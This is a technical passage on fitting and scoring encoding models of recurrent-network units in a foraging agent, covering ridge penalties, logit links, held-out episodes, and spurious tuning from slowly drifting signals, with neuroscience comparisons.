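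The cell state $c_t$ has no such limits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained small LSTMs to recognize strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, and found cells that counted up during the *a*'s and down during the *b*'s. The counting was still clear on a string of 1,000 *a*'s and 1,000 *b*'s, far longer than any in training. The GRUs they trained developed no clear counters. In an agent, a cell could count the steps since the last meal into the hundreds. Because the logit link needs fixed limits, a normal distribution with an identity link is the practical choice for $c_t$. Dividing $c_t$ by its standard deviation first makes units comparable. Like any slow unit, a cell that climbs throughout an episode will correlate with other variables that change slowly.

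Fits to the cell state $c_t$ and the output $h_t$ can disagree because the output gate changes from step to step. If the gate stayed constant, even at 0.05, it would only rescale the squashed cell state, and scale doesn't affect $R^2$. But a cell could track latitude all the time while its gate opened only when the agent was hungry, and the output would then depend on latitude and hunger in combination. Berg (2025), in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, trained an LSTM forager with 512 hidden units in a similar grid world and decoded its position from $h_t$. Fitting $c_t$ as well would show whether the network stores a position signal that reaches the output only some of the time.

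| Response | Range | Starting model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike count | 0, 1, 2, … | Poisson, logarithmic link | Variance may not equal the mean |
| GRU unit or LSTM output, mid-range | −1 to 1 | Normal, identity link | Predictions outside the range |
| GRU unit or LSTM output, often near a limit | −1 to 1 | Logit link after rescaling to 0–1 | A slow unit has no exact link |
| Rectified unit | 0 and above | Logistic part plus gamma part | Few active steps for the gamma part |
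| LSTM cell state | Unlimited | Normal, identity link | Drift over the episode |

### Estimating the weights

Least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) notes that the ridge solution differs from the least-squares solution only by the added term $\lambda I$. With any $\lambda$ above zero, the inverse exists even if two columns are identical or the agent never entered one of the bins. The unvisited bin gets a weight of exactly zero.

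Berg used ridge regression because some units stay inactive for entire episodes, which can make a decoder's weights very large. Inactivity doesn't cause this problem in an encoding model, because the unit's activity is the response. However, correlated predictors, such as light level and steps since the episode began, can make an encoding model's weights unstable. Without a penalty, one predictor might get a weight of 5 and the other −4.8, and refitting on new episodes could reverse the signs.

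The penalty depends on the units of measurement. If the researcher records distance in cells instead of hundreds of cells, the weight needed for the same effect is a hundred times smaller and is barely penalized. *Comparisons of penalized least squares methods by simulations* (2014) deals with this by giving every column a mean of zero and the same spread. It also centers the response, so the model needs no intercept. When a model does have an intercept, *Designing for Prediction* (2026) leaves it out of the penalty. Otherwise, for a unit whose activity stays near 0.9, the penalty would pull the whole baseline towards zero.

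A logit link has no closed-form solution. The standard method, iteratively reweighted least squares, solves a series of weighted linear regressions instead. From the current weights, the software computes the linear sum $\eta_t = x_t\beta$ and the expected rescaled activity $\mu_t = \sigma(\eta_t)$. It then builds a working response $u_t$ and a weight $w_t$ for each row:

$$u_t = \eta_t + \frac{p_t - \mu_t}{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}, \qquad w_t = \mu_t(1-\mu_t)$$

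The new coefficients are $(X^\top W X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top W u$, where $W$ is the diagonal matrix of row weights. The software repeats the cycle until the coefficients stop changing. *Post-selection inference for L1-penalized likelihood models* (2016) points out that with a normal response, $W$ is the identity matrix and the working response is $y$, so one round gives the least-squares answer.

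Suppose a single position bin has a mean activity of 0.8, which rescales to 0.9, and the fit has no penalty. At the starting point of $\eta = 0$, the expected value is 0.5 and the working response is $0.4/0.25 = 1.6$. The next rounds give 2.09, 2.19 and 2.20, and 2.20 corresponds to an activity of 0.8. The row weights never exceed 0.25, so 1,000 rows contribute at most 250 to $X^\top W X$. A penalty that suits the identity link will therefore usually be wrong for the logit link.

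The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is cross-validation, which fits the model with each of several penalties, typically spaced by factors of ten, and keeps the one that best predicts rows left out of the fit. For the forager, the rows left out should be whole episodes. Generalized cross-validation, which *Comparisons of penalized least squares methods by simulations* uses, approximates leaving out one row at a time. Since a slow unit hardly changes between steps, the rows next to the missing one nearly determine its value, and the method will tend to pick too small a penalty.

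Esmaeili and colleagues set the penalty separately for each neuron by evidence optimization. This treats the weights as random draws from a normal distribution and picks the spread of that distribution that makes the recorded data most probable. There is also a simple rule that *Designing for Prediction* traces to Hoerl and colleagues (1975), which divides the noise variance by the variance of the weights. With $K$ standardized predictors that together explain a share $\rho^2$ of the unit's variance, it comes to

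$$\lambda = \frac{K(1-\rho^2)}{\rho^2}$$

With 36 columns, the penalty is 36 if the columns explain half the variance and 324 if they explain a tenth. Weakly tuned units get heavier penalties, so if each unit has its own penalty, the sizes of the fitted weights exaggerate the differences between units. Both methods assume that errors are independent from row to row, but a recurrent unit's errors are correlated.

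### Four position bins by hand

Suppose the researcher divides the arena into four strips from north to south, and the agent spends 1,000 steps in each. A unit's mean activity in the strips is 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.8. The design matrix has one column per strip and no intercept. Each row contains a single 1, so $X^\top X$ is a diagonal matrix of step counts, and $X^\top y$ holds the sum of the unit's activity in each strip. For strip $k$, with $n_k$ steps and mean activity $m_k$, the ridge weight is

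$$\hat\beta_k = \frac{n_k\, m_k}{n_k + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the weights equal the four means. The maze maps in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* are in effect unpenalized fits of this kind.

With $\lambda = 250$, each weight is multiplied by $1000/1250$, or 0.8. The northern strip's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.64 and the others become 0.16, −0.16 and −0.64, so the map is flatter but has the same shape.

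Now suppose the agent spent only 50 steps in the northern strip, with the same mean activity of 0.8. The factor there is $50/300$, so the weight falls to about 0.13. The other three weights don't change. On the resulting map, the unit looks less active in the north than in the second strip, although its mean activity in the north is four times higher.

| Strip | Mean activity | No penalty | $\lambda = 250$, 1,000 steps in each | $\lambda = 250$, 50 steps in the north |
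|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Third | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| South | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.64 | −0.64 |

Leaving the intercept unpenalized doesn't solve this. The fitted intercept is −0.20, close to the average activity in the three well-visited strips, and the penalty shrinks the estimate for the northern strip towards that value, giving a predicted activity of −0.03 there.

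Shrinking a poorly measured weight is often sensible, since a mean based on few rows may be far off, but the penalty here is much too strong for that. If the unit's activity within a strip had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the rows were independent, the rule from Hoerl and colleagues would give a penalty of about 0.26. But a full model contains many other columns, all sharing one $\lambda$, and cross-validation may choose a large value because of correlated predictors elsewhere in the matrix, which would shrink the position bins' weights too.

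The forager visits the outer arena less often than the center, so this effect would fade the edges of every unit's map. The network could then appear to have learned a detailed map of the middle of the arena and a vague one of the rest. With a strong penalty, units that respond only in the outer bins could be left out of an estimate of the share of units that encode position, like the one by Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

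Scaling the columns before fitting changes the result. If the researcher divides each strip's column by its standard deviation, the rare strip's column gets larger values, so a smaller weight has the same effect. With 50 northern steps and $\lambda = 250$, the weight converted back to the original scale is 0.74 instead of 0.13. When the columns are uncorrelated and of equal length, ridge shrinks every weight by the same factor, a result that the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) includes as an exercise.

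The equal shrinkage factor in *Linear Model and Extensions* is a problem when some bins have few rows, because it shrinks those bins' noisy weights only slightly. It is safest to plot the unpenalized bin means and visit counts next to the fitted map.

### Adding the unit's own past

Models of spiking neurons often include the neuron's own recent activity as a predictor, partly because a neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike. The equivalent for unit 137 is a column containing $h_{t-1}^{137}$. Adding it will usually improve the fit sharply, since the GRU carries a share $1 - z_t$ of the old value forward at every step. If the update gate stayed at 0.01 and the candidate value varied at random, the previous value alone would predict about 98% of the unit's variance. Berg found that an agent's neighboring hidden states were highly similar over 2,000 consecutive steps.

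A score of 0.98 obtained this way shows that the unit is slow. It doesn't show what the unit responds to.

The behavioral weights also change meaning. Without the history column, the weight on latitude describes how the unit's level differs between north and south. With the column, it describes how latitude predicts the unit's next change, given its present level. Suppose the unit settles at 0.4 times the latitude when the agent stays in one place. With an update gate of 0.01, the model with history is

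$$h_t = 0.99\, h_{t-1} + 0.004 \times \text{latitude}_t$$

The weight on latitude has dropped from 0.4 to 0.004, but the dependence is the same. Dividing 0.004 by $1 - 0.99$ recovers the 0.4. A researcher who compared the two weights without this correction might conclude that the unit's own past accounted for the apparent tuning.

History is therefore best left out when the question is what the unit's activity varies with. It is useful when the question is what makes the unit change, such as whether a meal changes its activity on the next step. But a single fixed coefficient is only an approximation, because the gate changes with the input. The researcher can instead record $z_t$ and the candidate value directly and regress those on the behavioral variables, which is impossible with a neuron. It is best not to add the past of all 512 units, because together with the observation they determine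 unit 137's activity completely, so a flexible enough model would fit it perfectly without identifying any behavioral variable.

### Checking for a missing nonlinearity

A low score may mean that the unit doesn't depend on the chosen variables, or that it depends on them in a way the model can't express. Benjamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Machine Learning as a Benchmark for Fitting Neural Responses*, proposed testing this by giving the same predictors to a more flexible model and seeing whether it does better.

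They used three sets of recordings. Two came from monkeys moving a handle to reach targets on a screen, with 82 neurons in the motor cortex and 52 in the somatosensory cortex, which receives touch and limb-position signals. The third came from 58 neurons in the hippocampus of a rat foraging in an open arena. For each neuron they fitted a Poisson GLM, a neural network with two hidden layers, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. An ensemble then combined these predictions with those of a random forest, which also uses decision trees. They scored the predictions with a pseudo-$R^2$, a version of $R^2$ for counts, which is 0 for a model that always predicts the mean rate and 1 for perfect prediction.

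In the motor cortex, the size of the gap between the GLM and the more flexible models depended on how the researchers coded the predictors. Given the sine and cosine of the hand's direction of movement, the GLM did almost as well as the others. Given the direction as a plain angle in radians, the GLM predicted little more than the average rate, while the flexible models kept nearly all their accuracy. Both codings contain the same information, but a straight-line function of the angle can't fit a curve that returns to its starting value after a full circle.

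The GLM also scored lower than the neural network when its inputs were four raw variables describing the hand's position and velocity. It matched the neural network after six derived variables were added, such as speed and the sine and cosine of direction. The ensemble still scored 1.8 times as high as the GLM on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.2).

Results in the other two areas were similar. In the somatosensory cortex, the flexible models beat the GLM on all but three neurons. In the hippocampus, many neurons that scored near zero with the GLM scored above 0.2 with XGBoost or the ensemble. The GLM's position predictors there could describe only a single bump of activity in the arena, so a neuron active in two separate places would have looked untuned. But the neural network did poorly on most hippocampal neurons, whose median rate was only 0.2 spikes per second, and the GLM was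 the best model for some motor neurons when data were scarce.

Such a gap means that the predictors contain information about the neuron that the GLM's form can't capture. Benjamin and colleagues warn that the GLM's weights may then misrepresent which variables matter. Suppose unit 137's activity rises as the agent moves north when it is hungry, and falls by the same amount when it is full. If the agent spends equal time in both conditions at every latitude, the fitted weight on latitude is zero, although the unit depends on latitude at every step. A decision tree can find the pattern by splitting the data by hunger first. A researcher who suspects the pattern can add a column containing latitude multiplied by hunger, which lets the GLM fit it too.

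The missing term could be a curve in one variable or a combination of several, and the gap doesn't show which. Predictors can also be missing when there is no gap. If distance to water isn't in the logs, both models lack it and may score equally poorly.

In most of their analyses, Benjamin and colleagues assigned time bins to training and test sets at random, which can favor a flexible model over a GLM because it can learn from the bins just before and after the test bins. When they added the recent past of the neuron and the predictors, they used continuous blocks of time instead, and the flexible models still predicted better. The risk is greater with a slow GRU unit because position, light level and steps since the last meal can together nearly pinpoint a moment in an episode. XGBoost could memorize the unit's value at that moment and reproduce it for the next step. Its advantage is evidence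 that the GLM is missing a nonlinearity only if it remains in episodes held out from fitting.

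## Scoring the fit and deciding whether a unit is tuned

Fitting software returns weights for every unit, including units unrelated to the predictors. To decide whether unit 137 is tuned to latitude, the researcher needs a score for the fit and a threshold that units unrelated to latitude rarely exceed. The threshold is harder to set because a recurrent unit's activity changes slowly, while the usual significance tests treat every time step as independent.

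### Measures of fit

The unit from the ridge example gives a simple case for $R^2$. Its activity averaged 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.8 in four strips of the arena, with 1,000 steps in each. The overall mean is zero, so the variance between strips is $(0.64 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64)/4 = 0.34$. Suppose the activity also varies within the strips, with a variance of 0.16. A model that predicts each strip's mean leaves only the within-strip variance unexplained:

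$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.16}{0.34 + 0.16} = 0.68$$

The score on held-out data uses the same formula, with weights fitted to other episodes. It is negative if the predictions are less accurate than always predicting the unit's mean. Shrinking the weights lowers the score only slightly here. With a penalty of 250, the predictions are 0.8 times the strip means, which adds $0.2^2 \times 0.34 = 0.014$ to the squared error and lowers $R^2$ to 0.65.

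Some researchers report a squared correlation under the same name. Brünner, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Cell-type-specific representation of spatial context in the rat prefrontal cortex*, scored their GLMs by the squared correlation between predicted and actual activity in test data. This measure does not depend on the scale or sign of the predictions, so the shrunken model still gets 0.68. If the training episodes gave an upside-down map, with −0.8 in the north and 0.8 in the south, the squared correlation on the test data would also be 0.68, while $R^2$ would be −2.04.

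Other measures use the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the data. The log-likelihood $\ell$ adds up the logarithms of these values over time steps, and the gain is the difference between the model's $\ell$ and that of a model that always predicts the mean. For a normal distribution, with each model estimating its own error variance, the gain on the fitted data is

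$$\ell_{\text{model}} - \ell_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{n}{2}\ln(1 - R^2)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. For the four-strip unit this is 0.57 per step in natural-log units (nats), or 0.82 bits. The total over 4,000 steps is 2,279 nats, and it would double if the recording were twice as long. Comparing units therefore requires dividing by something. Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, divided by the neuron's number of spikes. A GRU unit has no spikes, so the number of steps is the natural choice.

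Deviance measures how far a model's log-likelihood $\ell$ falls short of that of a perfect model, which predicts every value exactly: $D = 2(\ell_{\text{perfect}} - \ell_{\text{model}})$. The deviance explained is $1 - D_{\text{model}}/D_{\text{mean}}$, where $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the deviance of a model that always predicts the mean. It equals $R^2$ for a normal distribution with fixed variance, but generally not for a Poisson distribution or a logit link. In all these cases, it runs from 0 for predicting the mean to 1 for perfect prediction.

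"Pseudo-$R^2$" is a label for several measures of this kind. Benjamin and colleagues used one of them, the deviance explained, for spike counts. Another, McFadden's, is $1 - \ell_{\text{model}}/\ell_{\text{mean}}$. It makes sense for counts and yes/no responses but not for a continuous unit, because a probability density depends on the scale of measurement. The four-strip unit scores 0.53 on McFadden's measure, but 0.17 if the researcher multiplies all its activity by ten and refits the model.

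| Measure | Four-strip unit | Comparison across units |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.68 | Yes, alongside each unit's variance |
| Squared correlation | 0.68 | Yes, but it hides errors of scale and sign |
| Deviance explained | 0.68 (normal distribution) | Between units with the same response distribution |
| McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$ | 0.53 | No, because it depends on the scale of the activity |
| Log-likelihood gain | 0.57 nats per step | Per step, between units with the same response distribution |

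If some units have an identity link and others a logit link, the simplest common measure of fit is $R^2$ on the original activity scale. Each unit's variance should be reported with it, because a unit that moves only between 0.50 and 0.51 can have the same $R^2$ as one that covers the whole range.

### Noise, missing variables and the wrong curve

Even a perfect model of a neuron would not reach an $R^2$ of 1, because neurons respond differently to repetitions of the same situation. Ioffe, Thiberge and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making*, where they fitted GLMs to neurons of mice running through a virtual maze. They averaged each neuron's responses in the test data for each distinct combination of behavioral variables. They treated these averages as the best possible predictions and their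 $R^2$ as a ceiling set by noise, then divided each model's $R^2$ by that ceiling.

If a neuron's response variance is 0.5, of which 0.2 follows the behavioral variables and 0.3 is noise, the ceiling is 0.4, and a model with an $R^2$ of 0.3 reaches 75% of it. The estimate of the ceiling depends on the number of repetitions. With only five repetitions per combination of variable values, each average also fits part of the noise in its five responses. This raises the apparent ceiling to 0.52, and the same model seems to reach only 58% of it.

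A GRU unit has no such ceiling, because replaying an episode's observations through the frozen network reproduces the unit's activity, apart from rounding error. The 0.32 that latitude leaves unexplained in the four-strip unit must therefore come from missing variables or a model of the wrong form.

Applying the neuroscientists' correction here would hide the variance that latitude leaves unexplained. The best prediction from the strips is the mean of each strip, which has an $R^2$ of 0.68. Dividing the model's $R^2$, also 0.68, by this supposed ceiling gives 1, which wrongly implies that latitude explains all the variance in the unit's activity.

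The strip means still help distinguish the two causes. A straight line through the four strips has an $R^2$ of 0.676, and no other curve across the strips could raise that by more than 0.004. The remaining variance must depend on differences in latitude within a strip or on other variables, such as hunger or the agent's route, perhaps in combination with latitude.

### Which steps to hold out

Holding out random time steps is the easiest split, but the least informative for a slow unit. If the unit's activity has a correlation of 0.99 between adjacent steps, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step, the two neighbors of a held-out step predict 99% of its variance.

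Flexible models such as XGBoost can exploit this, and so can an ordinary linear model. Suppose a single recording of 10,000 steps contains a unit and ten predictors that all vary this slowly and are unrelated to one another. Each series contains only about 100 independent values, as derived below, so ten weights will fit roughly 10% of the unit's variance by chance. Held-out steps scattered among the training steps share the same chance pattern, so the held-out $R^2$ is also about 0.1. In a new episode the pattern is absent and the fitted weights only add error, so the $R^2$ is about −0.1.

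Splitting the data into continuous blocks of time limits the leak to the edges of each block. Dropping about 300 steps on either side nearly removes it, since $0.99^{300}$ is 0.05. But the blocks still come from one episode in one arena, so a chance feature of the layout, such as a single lake in the north, affects both the training and test blocks.

Holding out whole episodes removes the leak between neighboring steps, but in ForageWorld it also changes the arena. Separating these two effects requires several episodes in the same arena. A unit might respond to a place defined by one arena's landmarks, such as the area next to a particular lake. Its map would then predict its activity in other episodes in that arena but not in new arenas. A low score in new arenas therefore rules out a fixed map relative to the starting point and the edges, but the unit could still be tuned to place.

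The final score will be too high if the researcher also uses the held-out episodes to make other choices, such as picking the ridge penalty or deciding which variables to include. In that case, the score should come from a further set of episodes.

### Deciding which variables to include

When there are several candidate variables, a common procedure is forward selection, which adds them to the model one at a time as long as each addition improves the predictions. Hardcastle and colleagues used it on 794 neurons from 14 mice that foraged for cereal in an open box. The neurons were in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. The candidate variables were the mouse's position (400 bins), head direction (18 bins), running speed (10 bins) and the phase of the theta rhythm (18 bins), a regular oscillation in the brain's electrical activity. The researchers fitted Poisson models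 with all 15 combinations of these variables and penalized differences between neighboring bins.

The search starts with the one-variable model that best predicts held-out data and compares it with the best two-variable model that includes the same variable. If the larger model predicts significantly better, it becomes the new starting point, and the search continues to three variables and then four. If the selected model doesn't predict better than a constant firing rate, the neuron counts as unclassified.

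"Significantly better" means a one-sided signed-rank test at the 0.05 level. Hardcastle and colleagues divided each recording into ten parts and held out each part in turn, which gave ten scores per model. The test ranks the ten differences in score between two models from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the parts where the larger model did worse. The larger model passes if this sum is at most 10, so it can do worse on the four parts with the smallest differences ($1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10$) and still pass.

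The test measures how consistently an added variable improves the log-likelihood rather than by how much, so a variable that improved it by a tiny amount in every part would pass. The ten differences also aren't independent, because any two training sets share eight of their nine parts. The procedure also picks the best variable using the same held-out scores that it then tests, which biases the test in that variable's favor. For the forager, each part should be a group of whole episodes, and an additional group should be held out for the final score.

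This method classified 561 of the 794 neurons (71%) as tuned to at least one of position, head direction and speed. Hardcastle and colleagues also tried an older method on the same neurons. It measures how closely a neuron's map matches a predefined shape, such as a hexagonal grid, and requires a score above the 99th percentile of scores from shuffled spikes. Only 332 neurons (42%) passed. The neurons that only the models detected included some with several preferred head directions and others that fired less as the mouse ran faster.

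Sarmashghi, Jadhav and Eden (2022), in *Integrating Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches for Neural Classification*, added variables in a fixed order. They recorded 254 neurons from the hippocampus of a rat running on a W-shaped track, and started from a model with a constant firing rate. They then added position, speed, direction of travel and theta phase in turn, testing each addition with the likelihood ratio

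$$\Lambda = 2\,(\ell_{\text{larger}} - \ell_{\text{smaller}})$$

If the added variable is irrelevant and the model is otherwise correct, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra weight. Testing stopped at the first variable that failed to reach $p < 0.01$, so a neuron that responded only to theta phase would have failed at position and been counted as untuned. But all 254 neurons passed for position and speed, 94% passed for direction, and 68% passed for theta phase. The position result is unsurprising because the electrodes had targeted neurons that respond to place.

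The likelihood-ratio test uses the same data for fitting and testing, and with many time steps it detects very small effects. With normally distributed errors and 10,000 steps, a single predictor is significant at the 0.01 level if it explains just 0.07% of the variance. The test also assumes that the model's errors are independent from step to step, which is far from true for a unit whose activity changes slowly.

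### Why slow signals look tuned

Consider a unit $x$ and a behavioral variable $y$ that have nothing to do with each other. Each keeps 99% of its previous value at every step and adds fresh noise:

$$x_t = 0.99\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is a first-order autoregressive series with coefficient $\varphi = 0.99$, and values $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\varphi^k$. If both series have mean 0 and variance 1, their sample correlation over $n$ steps is approximately $r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t x_t y_t$. Because the series are independent, the expected value of each product $x_s y_s x_t y_t$ splits into one factor for $x$ and one for $y$, both equal to $\varphi^{|s-t|}$. The variance of $r$ is then

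$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s,t}\varphi^{2|s-t|} \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\varphi^{2k}\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

With $\varphi = 0.99$, the last fraction is 99.5. The correlation therefore varies as much as it would in a sample of about 100 independent steps ($10{,}000/99.5$), and its standard deviation is about 0.1.

The standard 5% test for correlation assumes 10,000 independent steps and a standard deviation of 0.01, so any correlation beyond ±0.0196 counts as significant. That cutoff is only 0.2 of the true standard deviation, and a normal variable falls further than that from zero about 84% of the time. Among 512 units like this one, an average of 432 would pass the test even though none is tuned to the variable.

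Recording for longer doesn't lower the false-positive rate. Ten times as many steps would shrink both the true spread and the cutoff by the same factor, so the rate would stay at 84%. With 10,000 steps, a correct test would require a correlation of about 0.2.

The problem arises only when both series are slow. If their coefficients differ, $\varphi^2$ in the last fraction becomes the product of the two coefficients. A unit with a coefficient of 0.99 and a variable with a coefficient of 0.5 give a false-positive rate of about 25%. If either series has no memory, the rate is the intended 5%. Position, hunger and light level are therefore risky predictors for a slow unit, while the random part of the last action is fairly safe.

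Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that this problem could explain why many studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, that track "action values", the reward an animal expects from each available action. These values change slowly as the animal learns. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and paired them with simulated sessions of a learning task with two actions. The standard regression classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when chance should have produced slightly under 10%. It detected the same percentage of simulated neurons that did follow an action value.

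Real neurons gave similar results. The researchers paired recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats with the same simulated action values, and classified 36% of the motor cortex neurons and 23% of the auditory cortex neurons as tuned to them. Doubling the number of blocks in the task did not reduce the errors, and theory predicts more false positives for randomly drifting neurons as trials accumulate. Neither including spikes from earlier trials as predictors nor removing trends from the data solved the problem.

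The neuroscientist Guido Meijer made the same point as satire in 2021. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, he reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. A reviewer quoted in Peer Community in Neuroscience's *Can a mouse understand the crypto market?* (2021) said that the analysis counted spikes in 60-second bins, which neuroscientists almost never use. Such long bins average out fast changes in firing and leave the slow drift, which makes false correlations more likely. A GRU unit with a small update gate also averages its input over time, so the forager's units can show the same false correlations even when the analysis uses every step.

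### Remedies and what they miss

A better threshold comes from a null distribution, the scores that result when the researcher breaks the link between activity and behavior. The shuffle that breaks this link has to leave each series intact, because shuffling individual time steps also removes the slow changes in each series that caused the problem, and the resulting threshold is as lenient as the standard one.

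In a circular shift test, the researcher shifts the unit's activity by a random number of steps relative to the behavior, wraps the end of the recording around to the beginning, and refits the model. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution of scores. Shifts of a few steps barely change a slow series, so a recording of 10,000 steps has only on the order of a hundred shifts that give effectively different scores. The test can therefore support a $p$-value of about 0.01, but hardly one of 0.0001. Wrapping also joins the end of an episode to its start, so activity from when the agent was hungry and far from home is followed one step later by activity from when it was well fed and at the center of the arena.

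*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes a version without wrapping, which slides one series by up to $N$ steps in each direction past a segment of the other. The test rejects independence at level $\alpha$ if the unshifted score is among the top $\alpha(N+1)$. With 200 shifts each way and $\alpha = 0.05$, the unshifted score must be in the top 10 of 401. This rule is conservative and has half the power of an approximate test that is valid when $N$ is large. The shifted series must be stationary, meaning its statistical behavior doesn't change over time. The forager's position isn't stationary, because its loops widen over the episode. A unit's activity might be stationary if it settles down after the first few hundred steps and the researcher discards those steps.

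**Behavior from another episode.** If a unit really follows latitude, its activity should match the agent's latitude in the same episode better than latitude from other episodes. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a similar test for neurons, using other recording sessions instead of other episodes. In their simulations, it classified randomly drifting neurons as tuned at about the rate expected by chance, but it detected only 29% of true action-value neurons, compared with 42% for the standard regression. When they applied it to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia (which include the striatum), the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

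Another group responded by reanalyzing its own earlier recordings with this stricter test and with simulated behavior and neural activity. It concluded that slow drift could not explain all the action-value signals it had found, and so disputed the conclusion about the brain.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several methods on simulated drifting signals, and swapping sessions was one of the two that performed best. It requires many recordings under the same conditions, which are expensive with animals and cheap with agents. For the forager, the researcher lines up the episodes from their first steps and cuts each pair to the shorter length. With $B$ random reassignments of behavior to episodes, the $p$-value is

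$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of swapped scores at least as high as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

**Redrawing random events.** The other method that did best in Harris's comparison requires a signal that the experimenter generated at random. The experimenter generates more signals the same way and compares the neuron's activity with those. The forager's position doesn't qualify, because it depends on the agent's actions. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, developed exact tests for experiments where the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions. The same idea applies to single random events in a simulator. If a cow moves in a random direction, the researcher can redraw that direction using its probabilities at that step, given everything that had happened before. If a unit responds to the cow's movement, its activity should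 track the actual direction more closely than the redrawn ones.

Scoring a fit on whole held-out episodes removes most false tuning, because a chance match between two slow series won't recur in new episodes. But a held-out $R^2$ above zero is not by itself a test with a known error rate. Ioffe and colleagues used this rule to filter neurons for later analyses, and kept the models of 4,862 out of 6,695. As a criterion for tuning, it can be far too lenient. When a heavy ridge penalty shrinks the weights fitted to an unrelated unit almost to zero, the score lands just above zero nearly as often as just below. It is better to calculate the improvement over predicting the mean separately for each held-out episode and test whether it is consistently positive, treating episodes rather than steps as the independent samples.

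**Correction for many units.** Testing 512 units at the 5% level gives about 26 false positives even when the null distribution is right. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. Here a unit needs a $p$-value below about 0.0001 to pass, which takes at least 10,239 episode swaps. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. If 200 units pass with this rate set to 5%, about 10 of them should be false positives.

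Neither correction fixes a wrong null distribution. With the slow series from the calculation above, Bonferroni raises the cutoff from 0.0196 to 0.039, but chance alone often produces values above that, so about 356 of 512 unrelated units would still pass. Meijer's analysis had the same problem, as the reviewer noted.

Units in one network also vary together, so false positives tend to come in groups. If 150 units share a slow pattern that happens to match latitude in a few episodes, all 150 may pass at once. To allow for this, the researcher can apply each episode swap to all 512 units together and count how many pass. The counts from many swaps show how large a group of "tuned" units can arise by chance.

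### Trends that every episode shares

Suppose the agent eats the nearest cows first, so its hunger tends to grow during each episode. Unit 137's activity also rises with elapsed time, for reasons unrelated to food. If this shared trend accounts for 60% of the variance in each, and the remaining variance is independent, their correlation is 0.6 and hunger predicts 36% of the unit's variance.

Holding out whole episodes doesn't expose the error, because the held-out episodes have the same trend and their $R^2$ is also about 0.36. Circular shifts make the error look more convincing, because they move the unit's rise away from the rise in hunger, and most of the shifted scores are therefore lower than the real one. If the researcher shifts each of many episodes by a different amount, the $p$-value can be small enough to stay significant after a correction for 512 units.

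Swapping episodes instead keeps the trend in the null distribution. Hunger from one episode still rises alongside activity from another, so the swapped scores are also around 0.36 and the real score isn't unusually high. This protects against a false claim of tuning to hunger, but the trend still inflates the $R^2$. The test can also miss real tuning. If hunger followed almost the same course in every episode, even the activity of a unit that responded directly to hunger would match hunger from other episodes about as well as hunger from the same episode.

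Hunger and elapsed time rise together in every episode of this kind, so collecting more of them can't separate the two. The researcher can instead start episodes at random levels of food and light, provided that the agent still behaves normally. Alternatively, the researcher can include elapsed time in the model and measure hunger's unique contribution, the fall in held-out $R^2$ when hunger is left out.

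### The percentage of tuned units

Researchers often summarize a population by the percentage of neurons or units that pass a test. This percentage depends heavily on the amount of data and the threshold. Suppose every unit in a network has a true correlation of 0.1 with latitude, so that latitude explains 1% of each unit's variance. If 100 steps provide as much information as one independent sample, and the test correctly accounts for this, the results are approximately as follows.

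| Steps recorded | Tuned at $p < 0.05$ | Tuned at $p < 0.01$ | Estimated $R^2$ above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 89% | 72% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The network is the same in every row. With enough data, any dependence that isn't exactly zero becomes significant, and in a recurrent network few dependences are exactly zero. By contrast, more data brings the last column closer to the truth, which is that latitude doesn't explain more than 5% of the variance in any unit.

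Published percentages of significant neurons can hide small effects in the same way. In the study by Brünner and colleagues, each behavioral or task variable was significant in 47% of neurons on average, at $p < 0.01$. Models with all six variables explained an average of 7.0% of a neuron's variance, and position, the best single predictor, explained 2.5%.

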